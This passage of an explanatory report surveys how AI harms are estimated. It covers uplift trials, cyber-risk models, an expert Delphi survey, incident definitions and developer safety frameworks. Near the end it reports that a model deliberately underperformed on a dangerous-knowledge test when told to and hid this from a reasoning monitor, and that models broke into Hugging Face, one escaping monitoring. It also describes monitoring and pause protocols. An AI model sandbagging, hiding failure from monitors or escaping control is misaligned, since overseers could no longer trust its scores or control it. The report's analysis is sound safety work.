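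Participants' opinions were a poor guide to the models' effect. During the trial, people without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those who had one came to find it less helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Benchmarks can also mislead, since leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used only written and computer-based tasks. It recruited 10 novices without a scientific background and 47 with one. Such studies are easier to run, but they don't test the manual skills that make laboratory work hard to learn from text.

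Trial results also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, about half a year after the trial ended, and developers have since released much stronger models. The interval estimated in the trial does not apply to novices using those newer models.

### Models of cyber risk

Uplift trials are expensive and soon out of date, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, bases its estimates on benchmarks instead. Its method follows the same chain as the invoice example. It starts from the risk without AI and then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to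 nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

In one scenario, small criminal groups steal and lock the data of medium-sized firms and demand a ransom of about $100,000. These are the estimates without AI:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

About 10% of attempts succeed technically, and about 30% of the victims of successful attacks pay. The most likely values therefore imply 2,000 attempts, 200 successful attacks and 60 ransom payments a year, totalling $6 million. This total excludes the victims' other losses.

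The report shows where these inputs come from. Its estimate of 10 groups starts with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware providers. It assumes that a third of them are groups of the right kind, which it rounds down to 200. It then assumes that 40% of those attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those break in as the scenario describes. Some of these shares come from surveys by security companies, and some are guesses.

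To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and that criminals had full access to that system. The experts then estimated either how many criminal groups there would be or how likely a particular step in an attack would be to succeed. Once experts have done this for several tasks, an analyst can use a new model's benchmark score to look up the estimated risk.

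Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then take part in a discussion and a second round. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts.

In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The human estimates also had flaws. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, and another gave a figure three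 times lower than the figure without AI, which they had apparently overlooked.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for invoice fraud by amateurs. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI seemed to reduce it. The simulated experts reasoned that the tools of the time would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. This may be true, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimates without AI often had wide, lopsided ranges, while the simulated experts gave narrow, symmetrical ones.

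Narrowing the range of an estimate can change its mean even when the most likely value stays the same. Their formula for the mean adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides the sum by six. If the range is 1 to 40 and the most likely value is 10, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10. Expected damage then falls by about a quarter, although the estimator never suggested that AI would make the attack less likely.

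The researchers rightly advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their comparisons between scenarios may be more useful, for example to show defenders where AI helps attackers most. These comparisons also need care, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts who seem to underestimate quantities.

### False precision

Critics of such models object that multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks like a measurement. Small disagreements about each step become large ones when many steps are multiplied together. If an attack has ten steps and one expert gives each an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has an 11% chance. If another expert gives each step 70%, the chance falls to 3%. Few people could say with confidence whether 70% or 80% is right for any single step.

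The structure of the chain can be wrong as well. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting an attack into finer steps leaves out some routes an attacker could take, which makes the attack look less likely to succeed than it is. Experts may also picture different methods for different steps, so their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen.

The inputs may also depend on each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and notes that five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, while ten inputs form 45. According to the paper, most current models treat the inputs as independent and rarely justify it. The cyber models avoid part of this problem because experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. But the inputs for ransomware are still connected.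 Two of the three calculations behind the figure of 200 attempts per group divide a number of successful attacks by the assumed success rate. If that rate were 5% instead of 10%, those two calculations would give twice as many attempts, and the number of successful attacks would stay the same. A simulation that varies attempts and success rates separately leaves out this connection.

Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers are easier to criticise and correct than words. If a model predicts ten times the damage from cybercrime and losses don't change, people know that something needs revising, whereas a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can hardly be proved wrong. Published inputs also let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, the estimate of 10 ransomware groups depends on how common it is to steal data as well as lock it. The report cites very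 different figures for this, and the researchers settled on 40%. A reader who thinks that 80% is closer to the truth can see that the number of groups, and with it the expected damage, should double.

To test whether reviewers catch errors, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check. They had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one person and three errors, and it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

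The reply is a convincing argument for publishing the calculation but a weaker defence of the final figure, which readers may quote without the range. In the invoice example, it would be misleading to report only "$3.4 million", but not to report a range of $400,000 to $18 million and explain that its width is mostly due to two guesses. Some researchers avoid the problem by reporting only broad bands that each span a factor of ten or more.

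### Comparing estimates with later events

Estimates that anyone can correct are most useful if later events show which ones were wrong. Murray and colleagues write that there is too little data on AI-linked damage to validate their models this way. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of recent attacks limits how high the risk can have been. For instance, if nobody has carried out a certain kind of attack in 30 years, its rate was probably below one per decade, since a higher rate would have meant at least a 95% chance of an attack in that time. But this limit applies to the past, when would-be attackers had weaker AI or none.

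Cybercrime has the opposite problem. Attacks are common but poorly recorded. According to Jackson and colleagues, sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part. They also expect that comparing attacks with and without AI will get harder as criminals use AI in less obvious ways. Murray co-wrote the paper, so these criticisms come from an insider.

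The SaferAI estimates are also hard to test because they assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI, no safeguard stops them and defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues therefore say that the results are not a forecast. The warning is reasonable, but it weakens the argument that later losses will expose mistakes. If losses stayed flat, the estimates could be wrong, or criminals might have been slow to adopt AI, or firms might have improved their defences. In the invoice example, if only a third of the criminals used the new model, losses would rise by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.7. To produce a testable version, modellers would have to estimate how many attackers use AI and how defences change, and specify in advance which loss statistics they will use to judge the results.

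Estimates of a single step on the path to harm are easier to check than estimates of total losses. For example, experts can predict the result of an uplift trial from the models' benchmark scores before the trial ends, then compare their prediction with the result. If they had predicted from the strong biology scores of mid-2025 models that the models would make novices five times as likely to complete the core laboratory tasks, their estimate would have been well outside the interval that Hong and colleagues found.

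## How experts and other stakeholders reach agreement

Later events will show whether some estimates of harm were right, but a company or regulator usually has to act before then, so it needs other people to accept the estimate and the definitions and categories behind it. Those people can disagree about very different things. Suppose, as before, that a county's benefits tool wrongly refuses 8% of eligible seasonal workers and 2% of eligible people with steady wages.

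| Subject | Possible disagreement in the county | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Is a refusal an incident if a caseworker corrects it before the letter goes out? | A decision about what the count is for |
| Category | Is a wrongful refusal discrimination or a technical failure? | A decision, though tests can show whether raters apply the categories consistently |
| Size | Is the rate for seasonal workers really 8%? | Evidence, such as a larger sample of files |
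| Acceptability | Is 8% tolerable if the tool halves everyone's waiting time? | A value judgement, which evidence can inform |

Sidhu and colleagues argue that organisations must eventually reconcile their definitions of an incident, because legal duties depend on them. But several taxonomies can coexist, because they describe different aspects of an incident. The county can file the same refusal under "technical failure" to record its cause and under "discrimination" to record the harm.

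Evidence can in principle settle disputes about size, but for many AI risks there is little of it. Researchers then often ask experts.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds. They see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague, and the written reasons help people notice when they have misunderstood a question.

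Saeri and colleagues ran such a study from September to November 2025, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository as their list of risks. They admitted people with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five severity levels to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. For example, an expert on fraud might put 5 points on "negligible", 20 on "minor", 40 on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". This would mean a 10% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then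 averaged the experts' answers for each risk.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 industries are to each risk, and how responsible each type of actor is for addressing it.

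In later rounds, the experts saw charts of the earlier ratings, the written comments and a language model's summary of those comments. The form already contained their own previous answers, which they could change. Ratings can converge because people learn from each other, but also because dissenters drop out or give in to the majority.

### The estimated chance of catastrophe

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years for each of 18 of the 24 risks. A catastrophe could be more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

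| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (races to deploy AI) | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

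The intervals show how much each average might change with another group of similar experts. They don't show how widely individual experts disagreed or how likely the average is to be right. The first four intervals overlap so much that the order of those risks means little.

Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a combined probability for the 18 risks, because they didn't ask for one and the risks are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely, but the chance might be little more than 21.5% if they mostly described the same few disasters.

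The paper is less careful about what level of risk counts as acceptable. According to a footnote, the percentages summarise experts' beliefs rather than real-world frequencies, and 10% is only a convenient reference level. Yet the paper's discussion section cites US guidelines on dam safety to argue that many risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". That conclusion depends on assuming that the experts' beliefs are a usable estimate of how often catastrophes happen, and that society should tolerate no more risk from AI than from dams. The survey doesn't establish either assumption, though both may be reasonable.

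Other researchers already use the ratings. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares them with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge, to see whether the companies mention the most severe ones.

### Where the panel agreed

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues define consensus as at least 90% of ratings lying within one point of the median (the middle rating when all are put in order). The study has no consensus test for severity, so the 18 risks come from averaging, which may hide sharp disagreement.

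By this standard, the experts agreed most about extreme cases. The results pair each actor with each risk, such as AI users with power centralisation. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable").

The contrast may come partly from the rule. The paper's methods section adds a second condition, that more than 60% of the experts choose the median itself, though a supplement gives this figure as 50%. A median of 5 nearly guarantees that the ratings meet this condition, because 5 is the top of the scale and can be the median only if more than half of the experts chose it. A median of 3 doesn't require a majority. If 35% of experts answer 2, 30% answer 3 and 35% answer 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but the cell fails the second condition.

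The results section mentions only the 90% rule. If the researchers used only that rule, the contrast is more impressive, because three of the five possible answers are within one point of 3, but only two are within one point of 5.

The panel was also divided about priorities. Each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation (22.1%). No risk came close to a majority, but there was some agreement, because each risk would have received about 12.5% if every expert had picked three at random.

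The experts' top concerns didn't always match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their field especially memorable, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

### Testing the catastrophe figures

The choice of experts is one reason for caution. People may work on AI risk because they are worried about it, and the study let people nominate themselves. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Worried people may have been more likely to accept.

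Who answers a survey can greatly affect its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to the self-selected audience, but the wording, answer format and date also differed.

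Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than others and less accurate than people with a record of good forecasts. They chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that most forecasters lack. That knowledge is a good reason to trust the panel's descriptions of how harm might occur, but a weaker reason to trust its percentages.

A few high estimates can also pull the average well above what most experts think. If eight of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 85%, the average is 21%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average was 16.2%, more than three times the median. The Delphi experts also disagreed sharply about the likelihood of catastrophe, so their medians may be well below the published averages.

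The wording of the severity scale can be read in different ways, and an expert who adds up ordinary losses over several years can predict a "catastrophic" harm without expecting any single disaster. For example, one expert thought that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, the threshold for "catastrophic", but the cost for a single year falls into a gap in the scale between "severe" and "catastrophic".

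Another expert asked what to compare the harm with, citing kidney function formulas that make some patients seem too healthy for a transplant. The expert wondered whether to count all the resulting deaths or compare them with the most plausible alternative, which might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. Saeri and colleagues accept that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below 10%.

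Experts may also have imagined different futures. "Pragmatic mitigations" could mean routine safety testing to one person and strict liability laws to another. The researchers kept the description short because they feared a more specific one, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers. They add that the experts who tested a draft survey took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures. Keeping the description short makes sense, but it means that the drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

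Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues reply that these tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, whereas their own definition requires only 1 million deaths or an equivalent harm. They consider their results broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with estimates on forecasting platforms, citing a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

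*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June, supports the reply about definitions. It asked forecasters about both a smaller and an extreme event. The median AI expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The estimated chance of AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period was much lower, at 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave the smaller event a 70% chance, so they are not always less worried than AI experts.

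Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the estimates, though. Both groups gave a 25% chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031. If, as seems likely, this figure assumes that the event happens before 2050, the experts' overall chance for 2031 is only about 16%. The Delphi experts gave more than 20% to each of two risks, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Some of this gap probably arises because the Delphi study also counts slow losses and harm to democracy or privacy. Averaging and the choice of experts may explain some of the rest. The Delphi study is good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, but its percentages are a poor basis for calculating expected losses.

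### Who should act, and who can be harmed

The experts considered AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, which received median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks, compared with 2 or 3 for affected people.

Saeri and colleagues say disagreement about vulnerability is mostly empirical, because better data could show who is exposed to a risk. They say disagreement about responsibility is largely normative, because it depends on how people assign blame along a chain of causes. Suppose two companies' AI agents react to each other's trades and cause a market crash. Everyone may agree that a cloud company rented out the computers the agents ran on, but disagree about whether it had a duty to prevent the crash.

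Experts disagreed about how much responsibility AI developers should bear for harms that users cause. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers will make only blunt knives if society holds them responsible for stabbings. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, which the expert said should bear most of the blame for misinformation even though individuals share it.

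Some of the disagreement about responsibility is factual, however. One expert wanted to hold cloud companies more responsible for biased systems, arguing that many developers simply switch on the provider's bias detection and trust it. A survey could test whether developers do this, but not how much blame the provider deserves. The study can't separate these two questions, because it uses a single rating for an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm.

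The "AI welfare and rights" risk posed a more basic problem because it concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, but neither the list of actors nor the severity scale included AI systems. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. When rating responsibility, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans.

Saeri and colleagues therefore omit this risk from their main charts and warn readers not to take its low ratings as evidence that it is unimportant. *Unmitigated?* also omits it. But it is still included in the Delphi study's claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations. Experts need to agree on who can suffer a harm before they can usefully estimate its size.

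### Negotiating a definition at the OECD

Governments can negotiate a definition of an AI incident, but an organisation can't find the correct one by surveying experts. The OECD negotiated its definition in three steps. Its *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (2023) compared the terms already in use for AI and in other fields. Perset and Aranda published the definitions of an incident and a hazard in 2024, and Perset and colleagues published a common framework for reporting them in 2025.

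OECD staff drafted the definitions and the framework, and an expert group discussed the definitions at six meetings and the framework at four. Government delegates commented on the framework, as did bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, then approved it by written procedure in December 2024.

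To decide what a report should contain, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible items of information from four existing systems. They kept items that appeared in at least three of the systems and added others that seemed essential. The final list has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Three of the four systems belong to the OECD (its classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls and its incidents monitor), and the fourth is the AI Incident Database. An item could therefore meet the three-system threshold by appearing only in OECD systems.

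Governments could agree on the text partly because it leaves difficult questions to them. For example, the definition's harms include a breach of "applicable law" that protects intellectual property. If training a model on novels is illegal in one country and legal in another, the same act can be an incident only in the first. The OECD's policy database entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists the framework as non-binding. Governments have agreed on how to describe an incident, but each still decides what companies must report and what happens afterwards.

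Other organisations kept their own definitions even after taking part in the negotiations. Heather Frase, who co-wrote the CSET framework, and Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database both contributed to the OECD's reporting framework, but their own projects still treat near misses differently from the OECD.

### A taxonomy made by volunteers

The AIAAIC repository took a more open approach to choosing its categories. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, explain that existing taxonomies mostly served practitioners and governments, while the public often found them unclear. In June 2023, AIAAIC invited anyone interested to help write a new one. More than 25 volunteers joined, including journalists, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists.

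The volunteer group met at least every two weeks and decided by "rough consensus", a rule that comes from the engineers who set internet standards. It requires a group to consider every objection, but the group can go ahead even if some people still object. The volunteers surveyed about 50 people (mostly users of the repository), studied earlier taxonomies and human-rights charters, and asked outside experts to comment on a draft.

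They then tested the draft on 39 real incidents, making more than 1,000 annotations in nine rounds between February and April 2024. A program calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. Like kappa, this statistic measures agreement beyond chance, but it can handle more than two raters. Where the annotators disagreed, the group discussed the case and revised the definitions.

The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Annotators can record several harms for one incident, so they don't have to agree on which is the most important. If a system damages many people's health, for example, an annotator can record both "personal health deterioration" and "damage to public health".

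This method works well for finding vague definitions, but not for resolving differences in values. The annotators had also written the definitions, so they may have shared an understanding that the definitions don't state. Abercrombie and colleagues report no values for alpha and acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. The group also made its task easier by limiting itself to near-term and documented harms, so it didn't have to agree on how to treat speculative catastrophes.

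### How public and expert views differ

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) compared the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academics who work on AI. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" or "AI considers humans as a threat". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

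| Average rating | Public | Academic experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 13 | 25 |
| Risk | 35 | 19 |
| Benefit | −5 | 15 |
| Overall value (negative to positive) | −20 | −4 |

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit influenced their overall judgement:

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

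An additional 10 points of risk thus lowers the overall rating by 3.6 points for the public and by about 2 points for the experts. The researchers emphasise this difference in weighting, but it explains very little of the gap in the average ratings, which arises mainly because the two groups see different amounts of risk and benefit. Putting the public's ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula still gives about −20, while the result rises to about 0 when the experts' ratings are put into the public's formula.

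Better information might not close such a gap, because the question about risk asked how risky a development would be "for yourself personally". A professor and a call-centre worker could give different answers about automation and both be right about their own prospects. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but dropped that question from the analysis because the answers were so similar. Expertise may not explain the whole gap either, since the experts had a median age of 36.5, against 51 for the public, and 78% of them were men.

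The public and the experts largely agreed about which developments were more likely than others (correlation 0.73). The public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or make people lonely than the experts did. The experts were more inclined to expect that AI would improve people's health, but also that it would favour certain groups of people.

The public is sometimes less pessimistic about AI than experts are. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, the public estimated 35% and experts estimated 62%. A person can feel threatened by many uses of AI and still consider a single large disaster unlikely, so the public's apparent view of AI risk depends a good deal on the question asked.

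People can also rate only the harms they notice. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios based on reported incidents. Eight specialists had first agreed on what went wrong in each scenario. The participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of earlier ones, such as developers collecting data improperly. Many wanted users and the public, as well as governments and companies, to help address the risks. The Delphi experts gave users at most moderate responsibility.

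### Who is missing

Saeri and colleagues limited their panel to people who worked on AI risk, so nobody joined simply as an AI user or an affected person, the groups the panel considered most vulnerable. Of the 211 experts whose region the paper records, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Only nine worked for a frontier AI company, although the panel held the developers of general-purpose AI largely responsible for most of the risks.

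Trade unions and civil society had representatives at the OECD, which gave workers and consumers an indirect voice. The paper on the reporting framework lists 44 contributors, including officials from India, Brazil and Mexico, but no African or Chinese institutions among their affiliations. Anyone could answer AIAAIC's call, but taking part required time for unpaid meetings every two weeks. Twelve of the taxonomy's 16 authors gave European affiliations. The public surveys reached more ordinary people, but respondents could react only to scenarios that researchers had written.

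How much it matters that a group is missing from a panel depends on the question. With good records, a statistician can estimate how often the county wrongly refuses seasonal workers without having any of them on the panel. The workers have a much stronger claim to take part when the county decides whether faster decisions for everyone else justify those refusals.

Some people, however, worked on more than one of these projects. McGregor contributed to the OECD's framework and co-authored the Delphi study, and Delaram Golpayegani co-authored both the Delphi study and the AIAAIC taxonomy. When these projects reach similar conclusions, those conclusions are therefore not entirely independent.

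## How developers use harm measurements in safety decisions

Companies that build the most capable AI models have to act on estimates of harm before anyone has agreed on them. They decide whether to keep training a model, who may use it and which safeguards it needs. Several companies have published rules for making these decisions about the worst harms, known as frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that specify in their policies who is accountable, but only eight that set conditions for halting development.

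### From thousands of deaths to a test score

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gave nearly the same figures for catastrophic harm in the first version of its policy in 2023. The companies presumably meant only to indicate a rough size. If the two thresholds were treated as equally bad, one death or grave injury would be about as bad as $100 million in damage, which is ten times the value of a statistical life that US agencies use.

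The frameworks use a model's capabilities as proxies for such harms. A threshold is a level of capability that triggers a specified action. The table compares the versions of the frameworks in force in late 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | The same weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
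| Evidence | Test scores and expert assessment | Tests meant to rule the capability out | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds |
| What follows | Safeguards before release or, at the top level, during development | A higher level of safeguards, or a pause | A response plan that internal councils approve |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

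Anthropic has changed its rules the most since 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that unconditional promise. It contains safety recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own work and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. It also requires Anthropic to write risk reports and sets rules for publishing them and having outsiders review them. Anthropic (2026) presents the new version as a gain in transparency and accountability. Outsiders may well learn more about how the company weighs a risk,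 but they can no longer rely on a fixed point at which it has promised to stop. Version 3.3 took effect in May 2026.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made smaller changes. It added "tracked capability levels" in some domains alongside the existing critical ones. According to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also merged misalignment with AI research and added a section on governance that the reviewer considers thin.

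OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its April 2025 framework, but still applied that framework to GPT-6 Astra the following month.

### Astra's biology scores

A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as High for biology and chemistry, Critical for cybersecurity and below High for self-improvement.

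OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI suspects that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it gave Astra four written tests on finding and fixing mistakes in experiments. Astra refused many of the questions but might have known the answers, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound on its score by counting every refusal as correct.

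| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Whether Astra reaches the threshold for tacit knowledge depends on how refusals are counted. Its scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors on 60 questions. The threshold is 48 correct answers, so Astra would have had to answer at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. It probably would have, because it answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, though the refused questions may have been harder.

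Three of the four upper bounds exceed their thresholds, and OpenAI has used its judgement to treat Astra as High "precautionarily". It thinks two of the three tests may now be too easy to be informative and is considering retiring them. It adds that laboratory trials might change the conclusion. The thresholds are based on expert performance. For example, 31% is roughly the score that a virologist needs to beat four out of five colleagues. That is a demanding standard, but the uplift trial suggests that such scores poorly predict what a novice will manage in a laboratory.

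To check for Critical capability, OpenAI ran four further tests in which Astra had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it doesn't have Critical capability in biology. OpenAI writes that setting a threshold was difficult for three of these tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes the thresholds as preliminary. In the fourth test, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If OpenAI had set the threshold at 0.500, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have passed.

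Low scores are also reassuring only if the model was trying. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra did this of its own accord, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment shows that Astra can usually hide deliberate failure from the monitor when told to. It isn't evidence that Astra did so in the biology tests, where a version trained not to refuse got similar scores. Still, the finding weakens any argument that relies on a low score, including the argument that Astra isn't Critical in biology.

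### A threshold without a number

OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability by what a model can do, not by a score. A model meets the definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Astra got 100% on a public benchmark of known browser flaws. OpenAI discounted this result because Astra seemed to remember some of the flaws from its training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and found two flaws that nobody had known about. In another internal test, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

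Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI decided on this evidence that Astra meets the threshold. Extrapolating from these results to "many" critical systems seems reasonable, but another company could have waited for more evidence.

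On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. Although still unsure, OpenAI from then on used software tools to monitor everything Astra did, including when it was not being trained or tested. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

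OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the Hugging Face platform in July. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring had not covered the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated its capability. A rule that makes safeguards depend on measured capability can fail in this way, because an estimate that is too low leaves the company without safeguards when it needs them.

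### Deciding that the safeguards suffice

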